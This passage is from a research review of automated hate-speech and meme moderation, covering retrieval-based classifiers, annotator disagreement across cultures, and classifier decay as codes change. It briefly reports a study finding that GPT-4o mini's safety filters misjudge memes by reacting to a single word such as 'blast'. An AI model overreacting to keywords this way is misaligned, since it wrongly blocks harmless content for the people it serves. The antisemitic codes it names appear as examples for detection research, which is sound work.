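The function $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and a positive total gives a score above 0.5.

In an invented case with $K=5$, a platform has collected its Pepe memes mainly from American extremist forums, and a user in Hong Kong posts Pepe in a protester's helmet. The closest matches are three hateful memes with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and two harmless ones with 0.6 and 0.5. Subtracting the harmless similarities from the hateful ones gives a total of 1.3 and a score of 0.79, so the system classifies the post as hateful. A moderator then adds three harmless Hong Kong memes to the database, with similarities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92. They displace the three weakest matches,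 which lowers the total to −1.1 and the score to 0.25, so the system now classifies the post as harmless without any retraining.

To measure the benefit on unfamiliar memes, Mei and colleagues trained models on one collection and tested them on another. They trained on HarMeme for the Hateful Memes test and on Hateful Memes for all the others. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B in percent:

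| Test collection | Ordinary training, no examples | Ordinary training, four examples in the prompt | New training and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | 55.2 | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| MAMI (misogyny) | 61.9 | 66.0 | 75.6 |
| Harm-P | 54.7 | 56.4 | 64.5 |
| Hateful Memes | 64.1 | 60.6 | 69.3 |
| PrideMM | 64.5 | 55.4 | 69.3 |
| MultiOFF | 63.1 | 62.0 | 63.8 |

The gain over the better of the two alternatives ranges from 19.3 points on HarMeme to 0.7 on MultiOFF. Labelled examples in the prompt were an unreliable substitute and made the model less accurate on three of the six collections.

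Retrieval accounts for only part of these gains, because the last column also reflects the new training method. The database also contained labelled memes from the same collection as the test. A platform has no such examples when a new kind of meme first appears, so somebody has to recognise and label the first ones. The lookup made almost no difference on familiar material. A model trained and tested on Hateful Memes reached 81.8% with the vote and 82.1% without it.

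Other systems give a model what they retrieve as evidence. *Evolver* (2024) finds older memes from which a new one may derive, has a multimodal model summarise features such as their hateful components, and adds the summary to the prompt. This could mislead a model about an innocent Pepe meme, since many related memes are hateful. *EXPLAINHM++* (2025) has models write arguments for both a harmful and a harmless reading before it decides between them, which should make it harder for one kind of evidence to dominate.

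### Tracing a meme's variants

*Evolver* builds on research into how memes develop from earlier ones. Platforms can block exact and near copies of a banned image by comparing digital fingerprints, called hashes. A variant that merges the image with another picture may have a very different hash, so this method can miss it.

Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, looked for such variants among 12.5 million pairs of images and texts from 4chan. Their main case was the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature of a Jewish man that first appeared in a white supremacist newspaper in 1992. They used the fact that CLIP embeddings roughly add up. If $e$ stands for an image's embedding, then

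$$e_{\text{variant}} \approx e_{\text{original}} + e_{\text{source}}$$

The "source" is the other picture combined with the caricature, such as a portrait of a politician. The researchers could therefore search for images close to such a sum and trace each one back to the pictures it was probably made from.

They found 3,321 apparent variants. A search based on resemblance could also return ordinary pictures of Jewish people. A platform that automatically removed every match might delete people's photos because software had associated them with an antisemitic cartoon. Like the tools that look for new code words, the method is better suited to finding material for people to check.

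Finding variants of Pepe would be less useful than finding variants of the Happy Merchant, because a genuine Pepe variant could mean almost anything. The Happy Merchant was antisemitic from the start, so a genuine variant is strong evidence of hostility unless someone is quoting it.

### Where the errors come from

Some mistakes happen because a model misreads the text or picture before it interprets the meme. Real memes use distorted lettering, busy backgrounds and several blocks of text, and software that misreads one word can miss the point of the caption. The Hateful Memes dataset can't measure text-reading errors because it supplies the captions as text. Mei and colleagues found that their system failed to recognise subtle visual details, and a small badge or hand gesture may be the only difference between a hateful version of a character and an innocent one.

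A model can also read everything in a meme correctly and still miss the reference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined how vision-language models justified their verdicts on memes, and describes models missing coded hate and overreacting to keywords. Some verdicts were right but rested on flawed reasoning, as in Kruk and colleagues' tests on text. Better training may reduce this problem. When a language model compared explanations with human-written ones, it preferred those from Mei and colleagues' method in 61.5% of cases and those from ordinary training in 24.7%.

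Safety filters may also cause errors by reacting to the image or the caption alone. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) argues that this model's filters do so. In one example, the caption contains the word "blast". The word suggests an explosion when the image shows a man in traditional dress, which makes the meme a racist stereotype, but it means a good time when the image shows friends dancing at a concert. A filter that reacts only to the word would treat both memes the same way and misjudge one of them.

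Irony is harder, because a model that detects the joke still can't determine whether the author means what it says. Some people post the meme "Hitler did nothing wrong" to support Hitler and others post it to provoke, and the joke gives white supremacists plausible deniability. Viewers may not be able to tell the difference either, and a target may feel threatened in both cases.

The Hateful Memes dataset contains captioned pictures without the posts around them, so it can't be used to test whether a classifier recognises memes quoted in order to criticise them. If an extremist shares a Happy Merchant cartoon and a Jewish organisation reposts the same file with a warning, the two images have identical embeddings and retrieve identical neighbours. A larger retrieval database would not help, because only the accompanying post and the identity of the account differ.

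## Why annotators from different cultures disagree about harm

Before a classifier can learn to tell the Happy Merchant from a Hong Kong Pepe, people have to label examples of each. These annotators often disagree, and developers usually keep only the majority label, so the classifier can't learn which examples were disputed.

### From several judgements to one label

Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 20,148 posts in HateXplain, a public dataset, as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. If two annotators call a post hate speech and the third calls it offensive, majority voting makes the training target 100% hate speech, the same as if all three had agreed.

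A majority vote discards how many annotators disagreed, who they were and why they disagreed. Often nobody could find out who they were anyway. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 78 (more than half) that don't report annotators' demographics. It also counts 48 that use a simple majority and nine that drop disputed items, a practice that would tend to remove coded posts.

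Majority voting can lose a lot of information when a label depends on local knowledge. Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, collected 1,851 tweets from young people in Chicago who mentioned gang ties. Trained social work students and residents of the neighbourhoods the tweets came from labelled them. At least one annotator saw aggression in 457 tweets, but a majority saw it in only 185. For grief and other kinds of loss, the figures were 397 and 308. We can't tell from the vote whether the outvoted annotators were right about the threats they saw.

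### Three reasons for a split vote

Annotators may disagree because some of them don't know a code, because they know it but judge its harm differently, or because somebody was careless or the instructions were unclear. Take an invented case in which ten annotators label a post containing a number code. Three know the code. A researcher then explains it to the other seven and asks everyone to label the post again:

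| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Already knew the code, says hateful | 3 | 3 |
| Has just learned the code, says hateful | – | 4 |
| Has just learned the code, thinks the author was only quoting it | – | 2 |
| Doesn't know the code, says harmless | 6 | – |
| Clicks "harmless" on every post | 1 | 1 |
| **Majority label** | **Harmless, 7–3** | **Hateful, 7–3** |

The label has flipped, but 24 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators agree each time. An agreement score therefore can't show that the dissenters were the best-informed people in the group at first but not later.

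When most annotators don't know a code, adding more of them makes a majority vote more likely to miss coded hate. If 30% of annotators know the code and flag it, a random panel of three produces a "hateful" majority about 22% of the time, and a panel of five only about 16% of the time. Larger panels help when errors are random, but here most annotators make the same error.

Unequal knowledge is common even among people who share a language. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label each of 10,000 Persian tweets. Agreement by Fleiss' kappa, which is read on the same scale as Cohen's, was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful. It was only 0.43 for implicit hate that relied on a cultural or historical reference, mainly because some annotators recognised political or historical allusions that others missed. Agreement on sarcasm and figurative language was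 0.55, with annotators disagreeing about whether a tweet was hateful or merely critical.

Annotators can sometimes work out a code from its hostile context. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) describes an experiment in which annotators rated eight possible code words, such as "creatures", and two control words without being told what the codes meant. On material from a network of extremist authors and their followers, the majority's ratings still had an F1 of 0.93 for hateful use, though this figure is imprecise because it is based on only ten words.

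Annotators who don't know a code have no reason to press an "I don't understand" button, because the message seems clear to them. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) offered such a button to annotators around the world who were rating English comments. Annotators in North America, Oceania and Western Europe used it about 6% of the time, and those in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China about 2%. One might have expected the opposite, so the button may partly measure people's willingness to admit confusion. The researchers removed these answers before comparing the groups' ratings.

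Annotators for the HateXplain dataset highlighted the words that justified their labels, and their highlights suggest that some disagreement about harm is honest. Muhumuza and colleagues examined posts on which annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive". Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% agreed on at least half of the words that either had highlighted, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Careless readers would be unlikely to match so well. However, with three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, nobody can tell whether culture or personal taste divided them.

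In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, some of them anti-Black but free of slurs, such as "Where is white history month?" The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Conservatism had a weaker correlation in the same direction (−0.44). Black and white participants' average ratings of the posts' offensiveness were fairly close, at 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings. A developer who balanced a panel by race alone could therefore still get very different labels depending on its members' beliefs.

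Carelessness is easier to address, though the usual filters can remove sincere people too. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, excluded 19 of 123 people who rated the safety of chatbot conversations, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The same-label rule would exclude the tenth annotator in the example above, but also someone who honestly found every conversation safe. Clearer instructions help, but in an experiment cited in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved their opinions only partly towards it.

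### What an agreement score measures

Many of these studies report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For yes-or-no labels, $D_o$ is how often two annotators give the same post different labels. $D_e$ is how often two labels would differ if someone shuffled all the labels across the dataset. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. On a scale with more than two steps, larger differences between labels count for more.

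Suppose two annotators disagree 12% of the time. If half of all labels are "hateful", shuffled labels would differ 50% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.12/0.50 = 0.76. If only a tenth are "hateful", shuffled labels would differ 18% of the time, so alpha falls to 0.33 even though the annotators disagree just as often.

Researchers can also get a low alpha by deliberately choosing posts likely to divide annotators. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) used 30 artificial posts written to sound like ordinary opinion to outsiders but mean something different to people with experience of the targeted group. The 104 annotators, all in the United States or Canada, each rated ten posts on a five-point harm scale. Alpha was only 0.11 among the 44 who simply labelled the posts.

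The other 60 annotators first had a short conversation with a language model about their own experience of the topic. Their alpha was even lower (0.07), although they spent at least as long on the posts. They also rated the posts more harmful (3.12 against 2.78 on average) and chose "clearly harmful" almost twice as often. Munir and colleagues conclude that the conversation brought out different readings in different people. The annotators could also have given higher harm ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted. The lower agreement is evidence against this, since people trying to please would probably converge, but it doesn't rule it out.

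High agreement does not guarantee good data either. If none of the ten annotators in the earlier example had known the code, they would all have agreed on the wrong label.

### The same posts in different countries

Two studies had people in five countries judge identical material. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built a dataset called CREHate from English posts. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, used memes, translating the captions into each country's main language. Both took a majority vote of at least five annotators per country:

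| | CREHate (posts) | Multi3Hate (memes) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,580 | 300 |
| Annotators | 1,061 | 445 |
| Countries | Australia, UK, Singapore, South Africa, US | US, Germany, Mexico, India, China |
| All five countries agreed | 56.2% | 44% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Closest pair | Australia and UK, 83.7% | US and Germany, 78% |
| Most distant pair | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | US and India, 67% |
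| Two random groups of five annotators | 81% | 79% |
| Alpha within each country | 0.34–0.46 | 0.39–0.47 |

Two panels drawn at random, regardless of nationality, still disagreed on about a fifth of the items, so much of the disagreement between countries would probably have occurred anyway. Nationality added an average of about 2 percentage points for posts and 5 for memes. For the most distant pairs, it added 7 and 12 points. These gaps are statistically significant, and they may understate the effect of culture because the random panels mixed nationalities and so included some cultural disagreement.

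Some items required local knowledge. Only the German annotators labelled a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" as hateful. After New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne, people filed about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, which set off a dispute over refugee policy. An annotator who didn't know this could have taken the caption for a holiday joke.

Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India why the two countries' labels differed. Sensitivity about minority groups and differing social norms accounted for 53.6% of the reasons. Historical or political context, and stereotypes that don't exist in one of the countries, accounted for another 31%. The rest were ambiguous annotations (10.3%) and language errors (5.2%). On this evidence, differences in judgement mattered more than missing knowledge, and both mattered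 more than noise. But these figures probably understate how much missing knowledge matters for coded language, because the researchers had removed captions that relied on wordplay.

Sarcasm was the most common source of dispute in CREHate, followed by annotators' personal views on divisive topics. Two of the researchers reached this conclusion by classifying 400 disputed posts themselves, so it is an informed guess about what the annotators were thinking.

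D3CODE had 4,309 annotators in 21 countries label 4,554 comments. Davani and colleagues grouped the countries into eight regions and divided the agreement within each region by its agreement with other regions, a method that *GRASP* (2023) introduced. A ratio above 1 means that people agree more with others in their region than with people elsewhere. The ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.00 for the region around China. Agreement was low everywhere (0.09 to 0.14 within regions), partly because the researchers had chosen half of the comments for their potential to cause disagreement. The regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people.

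Disagreement of this kind also affects AI companies' safety tests. In the smaller DICES set, 104 Americans of different ages and ethnic backgrounds each rated all 350 chatbot conversations, most of which came from users trying to provoke an unsafe reply. The majority's verdict differed from a trust-and-safety expert's on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30%, while the reverse happened on only 4%. The experts may have known more about the harms, or they may have been applying a stricter company policy. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a similar dataset for AI-generated images, which has the same problem. The policy raters' demographics were not recorded, so the effect of their expertise can't be separated from that of their background.

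### Whose labels language models match

When Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4 on CREHate, its answers matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%. Singaporean annotators agreed less with one another, which makes their majority label harder for any model to match. But on posts where all of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4 still matched the American labels more often (95.3%) than the Singaporean ones (87.1%). When the prompt asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", GPT-4's agreement with the Singaporean labels fell slightly.

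Bui and colleagues found the same tendency in five models that can interpret images. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input format, the answers were closest to the American labels. Translating the prompt as well as the meme made little difference. The best model's accuracy ranged from 63.1% on Indian labels to 75.8% on American ones. A company that replaces human annotators with such a model could therefore unintentionally apply American judgements to Hindi content.

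Annotators within the United States also disagree. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts better reflected the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which language models leaned by default towards the views of White annotators. In one, the models also leaned towards the views of younger annotators, and in the other, telling the model an annotator's demographics rarely helped.

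These results involve models from 2025 or earlier, and today's models may be more even. Models also disagree with one another, as the seven systems in Fasching and Lelkes's comparison did. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) describes using eight open models to label Singaporean social media comments. The best model matched human judgements closely (a kappa of 0.91), but agreement between models never rose much above 0.42, so the researchers did not rely on any estimate of how much hate the comments contained.

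### Alternatives to a single majority label

One alternative is to train on the distribution of labels. A two-to-one split then becomes a soft label, a target of 67% hate speech and 33% offensive. Another is to predict each annotator's label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a research competition, tests both. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*. They had language models imitate individual annotators, then pooled the predictions into soft labels, with competitive results.

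Muhumuza and colleagues measured what these changes gain on HateXplain by training three versions of the same small model:

| | Majority label | Soft label | Separate output for each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers* | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

*On posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

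Neither alternative made the model more accurate on disputed posts. Both made it less confident in its wrong answers, which could help a platform decide which posts to send to a human reviewer. That only works if the model stays confident in its correct answers, which these figures don't measure. The test was also rather unfair to the alternatives. Accuracy counts only one answer per post as correct, even where the aim is to represent several, and the third model averaged the predictions for 106 annotators, which again obscures minority views.

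Adding annotators' demographics to models that predict their labels has had mixed results. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which grouping annotators by a single attribute, such as age, worked no better than grouping them at random. In its own tests, richer combinations of attributes did help. Research cited by Munir and colleagues suggests that an annotator's previous labels are a much better guide than demographics, but a new annotator has none. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which models of individual annotators did no better on new annotators than a model that used only the text.

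Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the operator of a classifier choose whose judgements count:

1. The operator allocates the seats on a jury, for example half to women or a third to Black annotators.
2. The system repeatedly fills those seats with randomly chosen annotators from the dataset who fit the description.
3. A model predicts how each juror would label the new post.
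4. The system averages the predictions within each jury and takes the median across juries as its verdict.

In the ten-annotator example, a jury that mirrored the original group would call the post harmless by 7–3. If the operator gave six of the ten seats to people who knew the code, the jury would call it hateful by 6–4, without anyone having to teach the other four. But the operator would need to know who understood the code, and datasets that record annotators' backgrounds usually cover traits such as age, gender and language rather than which codes they know. A juror's predicted vote also wouldn't reflect knowledge of a code that appeared after the real person finished labelling.

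*Beyond Demographics* notes that jury learning outperformed a text-only model. That comparison didn't include a model given each annotator's ID but not their demographics, so the gain might have come from modelling individual annotators rather than from using demographic information.

Choosing who sits on a jury of annotators is a political decision, and some operators will choose badly or to suit themselves. Majority voting involves a similar choice, since it lets whoever signed up for the work decide the label, but nobody has to justify that choice.

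### Groups, individuals and a single decision

National averages can hide differences within a country. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Singapore has large Chinese, Malay and Indian populations whose judgements might differ. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* found that the country's English, Chinese and Malay online communities differed most in whom they attacked and less in how or why. Even when a dataset records more than nationality, the cause of a judgement can be unclear. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) gives the example of a Christian man in the United States who labels a post hateful. His nationality, his religion or the combination might explain his judgement.

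Annotators from the targeted group won't necessarily agree with each other either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, agreement (alpha) among annotators judging slurs against their own community was 0.15 for LGBTQIA+ people, 0.06 for Black people and 0.21 for women, though each slur had only six to nine annotators. Munir and colleagues recruited half of their annotators for their direct experience of the topic, and this half rated the posts no more harmful than the other half did. Recruiting members of a group may add knowledge that a panel lacks, but treating their average rating as "the Black view" or "the Indian view" would be stereotyping.

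The makeup of an annotation panel matters most for borderline posts. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that, in a dataset of tweets labelled for sexism, Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of White annotators of calling a tweet sexist. Yet 92% of the variance lay between tweets, and demographics accounted for only part of the rest. Both findings can hold because multiplying the odds by 5.5 raises a 1% chance to only about 5%, which rarely changes a label, but raises a 50% chance to about 85%. Coded posts often fall in this borderline range for annotators who understand them.

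Even when a platform has recorded annotators' disagreement well, it still has to leave the post up or take it down. Knowing that 30% of annotators object doesn't settle whether that is enough to justify removing the post, but it helps to know why annotators disagree. If the other 70% have never heard of the code, it makes sense to explain it and ask them again. If they understand it and think it harmless, more information won't produce agreement, and someone has to write a rule and defend it. Bokaei and colleagues used a rule of this kind. They gave annotators detailed guidelines, treated agreement as a goal and discussed the cases that a vote couldn't settle. About 16% of the implicitly hateful tweets needed discussion, compared with 6% of the explicit ones.

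The people most likely to recognise a code are often those it targets, and Muhumuza and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats is psychologically harmful. They recommend voluntary participation, content warnings, fair pay and mental-health support. These measures make an informed label more expensive than a crowdworker's quick vote.

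## How quickly classifiers fall behind changing codes

Labels also go out of date because of temporal drift, a change in language or in what counts as harmful that makes older training data less representative. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues note in *Hatevolution* (2025) that "gammon" used to mean ham and has become a political insult. An annotator who marked the word harmless before that change was right, but a classifier trained on the label would now miss the insult.

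### New words, new meanings and new norms

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, define drift as a change in the joint distribution of content and labels. If $X$ is the content of a post and $y$ is its label, there is drift between times $t_0$ and $t_1$ when

$$p_{t_0}(X, y) \neq p_{t_1}(X, y)$$

The joint distribution is the product of two parts, $p(X)$ and $p(y \mid X)$. The first is how often people post a given text, and the second is how likely that text is to be harmful. Changes in language can affect either part:

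- New words change $p(X)$. "Gorillion", for example, is an invented number that Holocaust deniers use to mock the figure of six million murdered Jews. A classifier trained before anyone coined it has no evidence about what it means.
- New meanings for old words change $p(y \mid X)$. The sentence "what a gammon" is the same string of characters as before, but it is now more likely to be an insult.
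- Changed norms also affect $p(y \mid X)$, even if the meaning stays the same. Some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the COVID-19 pandemic. A newspaper might also decide to allow harsher comments, so that comments it used to reject become acceptable.

A classifier needs only more examples to handle new words, because the old labels are still correct. But when meanings or norms change, some old labels become wrong, and keeping them in the training data can make the classifier less accurate. Most studies can't separate these three changes because they often happen together. "Gammon," for example, changed its meaning, usual topic and tone at about the same time.

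### Words that keep their innocent meaning

A word can gain a hostile sense while people go on using the innocent one, which Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, call "polysemy retention". "Gammon", for example, still means ham on a menu. A developer therefore can't fix the classifier by changing the word's label from harmless to hateful. If "snowflake" were relabelled this way, the classifier would flag weather reports.

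HALTT is a list of 19 such English words, including "snowflake", "ratchet", "karen", "curry" and "swine". Franzese and colleagues selected them in four steps:

1. They merged nine lists of abusive words, with 21,263 entries in total. They kept words that had both an innocent and a derogatory definition and that occurred both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. This left 2,503 words.
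2. A small language model read each word's definitions, without the word itself, and judged whether they included both an offensive and an inoffensive sense. Hiding the word stopped the model from relying on its present reputation. This left 522.
3. Two larger models judged the remaining words, once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once in the role of a modern one. A word became a candidate if only one of the two "linguists" considered it hateful. After ten runs of each model, 23 words were on both models' lists.
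4. The researchers checked definitions and examples by hand and removed four words.

The list probably leaves out many words that belong on it, because single runs of the two models overlapped by only about 5%. It also can't show how fast the meanings changed, because the two collections of text are decades apart and the word counts don't separate innocent uses from hostile ones. All 19 words changed from innocent to hostile, the opposite of how a reclaimed term changes. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since old newspapers rarely printed slurs.

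Most of the 19 terms are also widely known insults, so they are easier cases than a code that only extremists understand. They would still be a useful test of whether a classifier that has learned the insult can avoid flagging the same word in a weather report. Franzese and colleagues propose this test but have not yet run it on any moderation system.

### How much accuracy old classifiers lose

In 2020, Komal Florio and colleagues published one of the first measurements of drift in hate-speech detection. They trained classifiers on Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on monthly samples from September 2018 to February 2019. Justen and colleagues report that within those six months, F1, a score from 0 to 1, fell by 0.227 for a version of the language model BERT and by 0.284 for a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier. Hateful tweets also became rarer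 over the period, which tends to lower precision, so the classifiers' ageing may not explain the whole loss.

Justen and colleagues designed a test that deals with this problem better. They had 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, of which professional moderators had rejected about 6.6%. One classifier learned only from comments posted before November 2019. The other learned from the same number of comments drawn from the whole period. The researchers then tested both on the same comments from the last eight months, leaving out any that either had trained on. The overall F1 was 0.590 for the classifier with older data and 0.632 for the other. The monthly scores were:

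| Month | Older data only | Data from whole period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The classifier with older data lost 0.182 between the first month and the last, and the other lost 0.121. Ageing may also explain some of the second loss, since only about a third of that classifier's training comments came from the test months, but the later comments may simply have been harder to classify. The gap between the two classifiers is therefore a better measure of ageing than either classifier's scores alone. It averaged about 0.04 in the first four months and 0.10 in the last four.

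The gap widened when the pandemic reached Germany. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in comments from January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in comments from March and April. Hardly any of the new words were codes. A classifier can miss abuse because the topic is new, even when nobody is trying to hide the abuse.

In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. Classifiers lost up to 0.31 F1 on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones, possibly because people keep discussing old stories, so newer comments still contain much of the older vocabulary.

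Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared five datasets. They first divided each one at random into training and test posts, as researchers usually do, and then divided it by date, so that the classifier trained on the oldest posts and faced the newest. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for BERT or its close relative RoBERTa:

| Dataset | Time span | Random split | Split by date | Loss |
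|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Italian, hate towards immigrants, Muslims and Roma | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |

No single decay rate fits all platforms and codes. The Chinese dataset covers almost three times as many months as the first English one, but the loss was about a twentieth as large. How the researchers collected the posts probably explains much of the difference. The English dataset came from searches for tweets about *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show, and many of the later abusive tweets attacked its contestants. The classifier had hardly any earlier examples from which to learn who they were. The Chinese dataset came from searches for general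 terms such as "feminism", which people used throughout the eight years.

On the English dataset, the errors were mostly missed abuse. A version of RoBERTa with extra training on hate speech caught 84% of the abusive tweets when the data was split randomly, but only 40% when it was split by date. The share of its flags that were correct rose from 83% to 88%, so a moderator who looked only at flagged posts would see no sign that the classifier was failing.

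Bokaei and colleagues tested a model trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 on Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. Its F1 was 88.4 for 2022 and 57.9 for 2013. The difference in dates alone doesn't explain this gap, because the early tweets were evidently harder for every model. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, scored 90.6 for 2022 and 59.9 for 2013, and a model trained on tweets from all ten years scored 90.3 and 64.0. The early tweets had a more varied vocabulary, and fewer of them were hateful.

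Recent training data also did little to improve detection of implicit hate. Even with tweets from every year, the two best trained models had F1 scores of only about 4 and 6 on implicit hate, compared with about 84 on explicit hate. One undetected tweet asked Iran's clerics what colour of rope they preferred, a reference to hanging that a model could miss even with up-to-date training data.

### Yearly scores for 20 language models

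Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and Perspective API, on 3,000 Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset. For most models, F1 on hateful posts fell between 2017 and 2022 while F1 on harmless posts rose. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too heavily on older associations, such as the one between "gammon" and ham.

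These yearly scores do not cleanly measure how the models age. The known cut-off dates for their training data run from September 2021 to October 2023, so most of the posts predate those cut-offs. If a longer gap between a post and the cut-off made the post harder for the models, the posts from 2017 should have been the hardest.

The mix of posts also changed, and the published scores make it possible to estimate by how much. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, labelled practically nothing hateful. If $s$ is the share of posts that are harmless, the F1 of such a model on harmless posts is

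$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

Its scores of 0.67 for 2017 and 0.83 for 2022 imply that the share of harmless posts rose from about 50% to about 70%. If GPT-4o had kept the same recall and false-positive rate, this change alone would have lowered its F1 on hateful posts from 0.76 to about 0.64, which accounts for most of the actual fall to 0.60.

A second experiment tested new words more directly. The researchers used 341 pairs of sentences in which one sentence had an ordinary word and the other had a recent coinage with the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". Both sentences in a pair should get the same label, but six of the 20 models gave them different labels in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. Some models never did, but only because they gave every sentence the same label. The coinages were mostly everyday words that could have appeared in the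 models' training data, so the experiment doesn't show how models handle new codes, which their users may want outsiders to misunderstand.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also asked whether models that rank highly on standard benchmarks with fixed examples rank highly on these two tests. Comparing four benchmarks with each test gave eight rank correlations between −0.31 and 0.19, all with 90% confidence intervals that include zero. For HateCheck and the yearly scores, for example, the correlation was −0.27, with an interval from −0.59 to 0.13. With only 20 models, the results are compatible with a moderate negative relationship, none, or a weak positive one. The results therefore don't establish that a good benchmark score indicates how well a model copes with changing language, or that the benchmarks mislead.

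### How a code leaves a forum

Unlike these studies, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's August 2026 study followed a particular code from its invention. It draws on about 305,000 antisemitic posts from more than 15 platforms. New terms often appear first on 4chan, where most fall out of use. People who also use larger platforms such as X bring some of the remaining terms there, and others pick them up without knowing where they came from.

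One of the study's four cases is a homophobic slur that 4chan users attach to other words, including "Jew". It has mostly stayed on 4chan, probably because nobody could mistake it for harmless slang. Another is "gorillion", which forum users had used at a low, steady rate for years. Its use on X rose sharply from October 2023, when the war in Gaza began, although its use on 4chan stayed about the same.

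"Goyslop" combines "goy", a Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, with "slop". It comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites promote unhealthy food to weaken everyone else. The word appeared almost only on forums through 2023, then surged on several platforms in late 2025. Health and wellness creators helped spread it, and one used it in 37 videos in six months.

The fourth case is the suffix "-maxxing", which began on incel forums and now appears in ordinary talk about self-improvement. Google searches for it were negligible until 2023 and peaked in early 2026. Extremists have since attached the suffix to words about Jews and the Holocaust, creating new hostile terms from a form that had become harmless.

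A classifier can fall behind because it never learned a code, or because people began using the code differently after it was trained. When only forum users wrote "goyslop", nearly every use was probably antisemitic. Many people now use it as a rude word for junk food or bad television and know little about the conspiracy theory behind it. A classifier that never learned the word misses the hostile uses, while one that learned it early from 4chan posts would flag a growing number of people who don't know the code.

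The Institute's figures are too rough to estimate how long a typical code takes to spread. It chose the four cases to illustrate different stages, and its search used about 1,000 known keywords, so it could easily have missed unlisted codes. Platforms also gave it different amounts of access to their posts. The Institute argues that embedding-based moderation systems will fail too, because a disguised term is close in meaning to normal talk about food or entertainment. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

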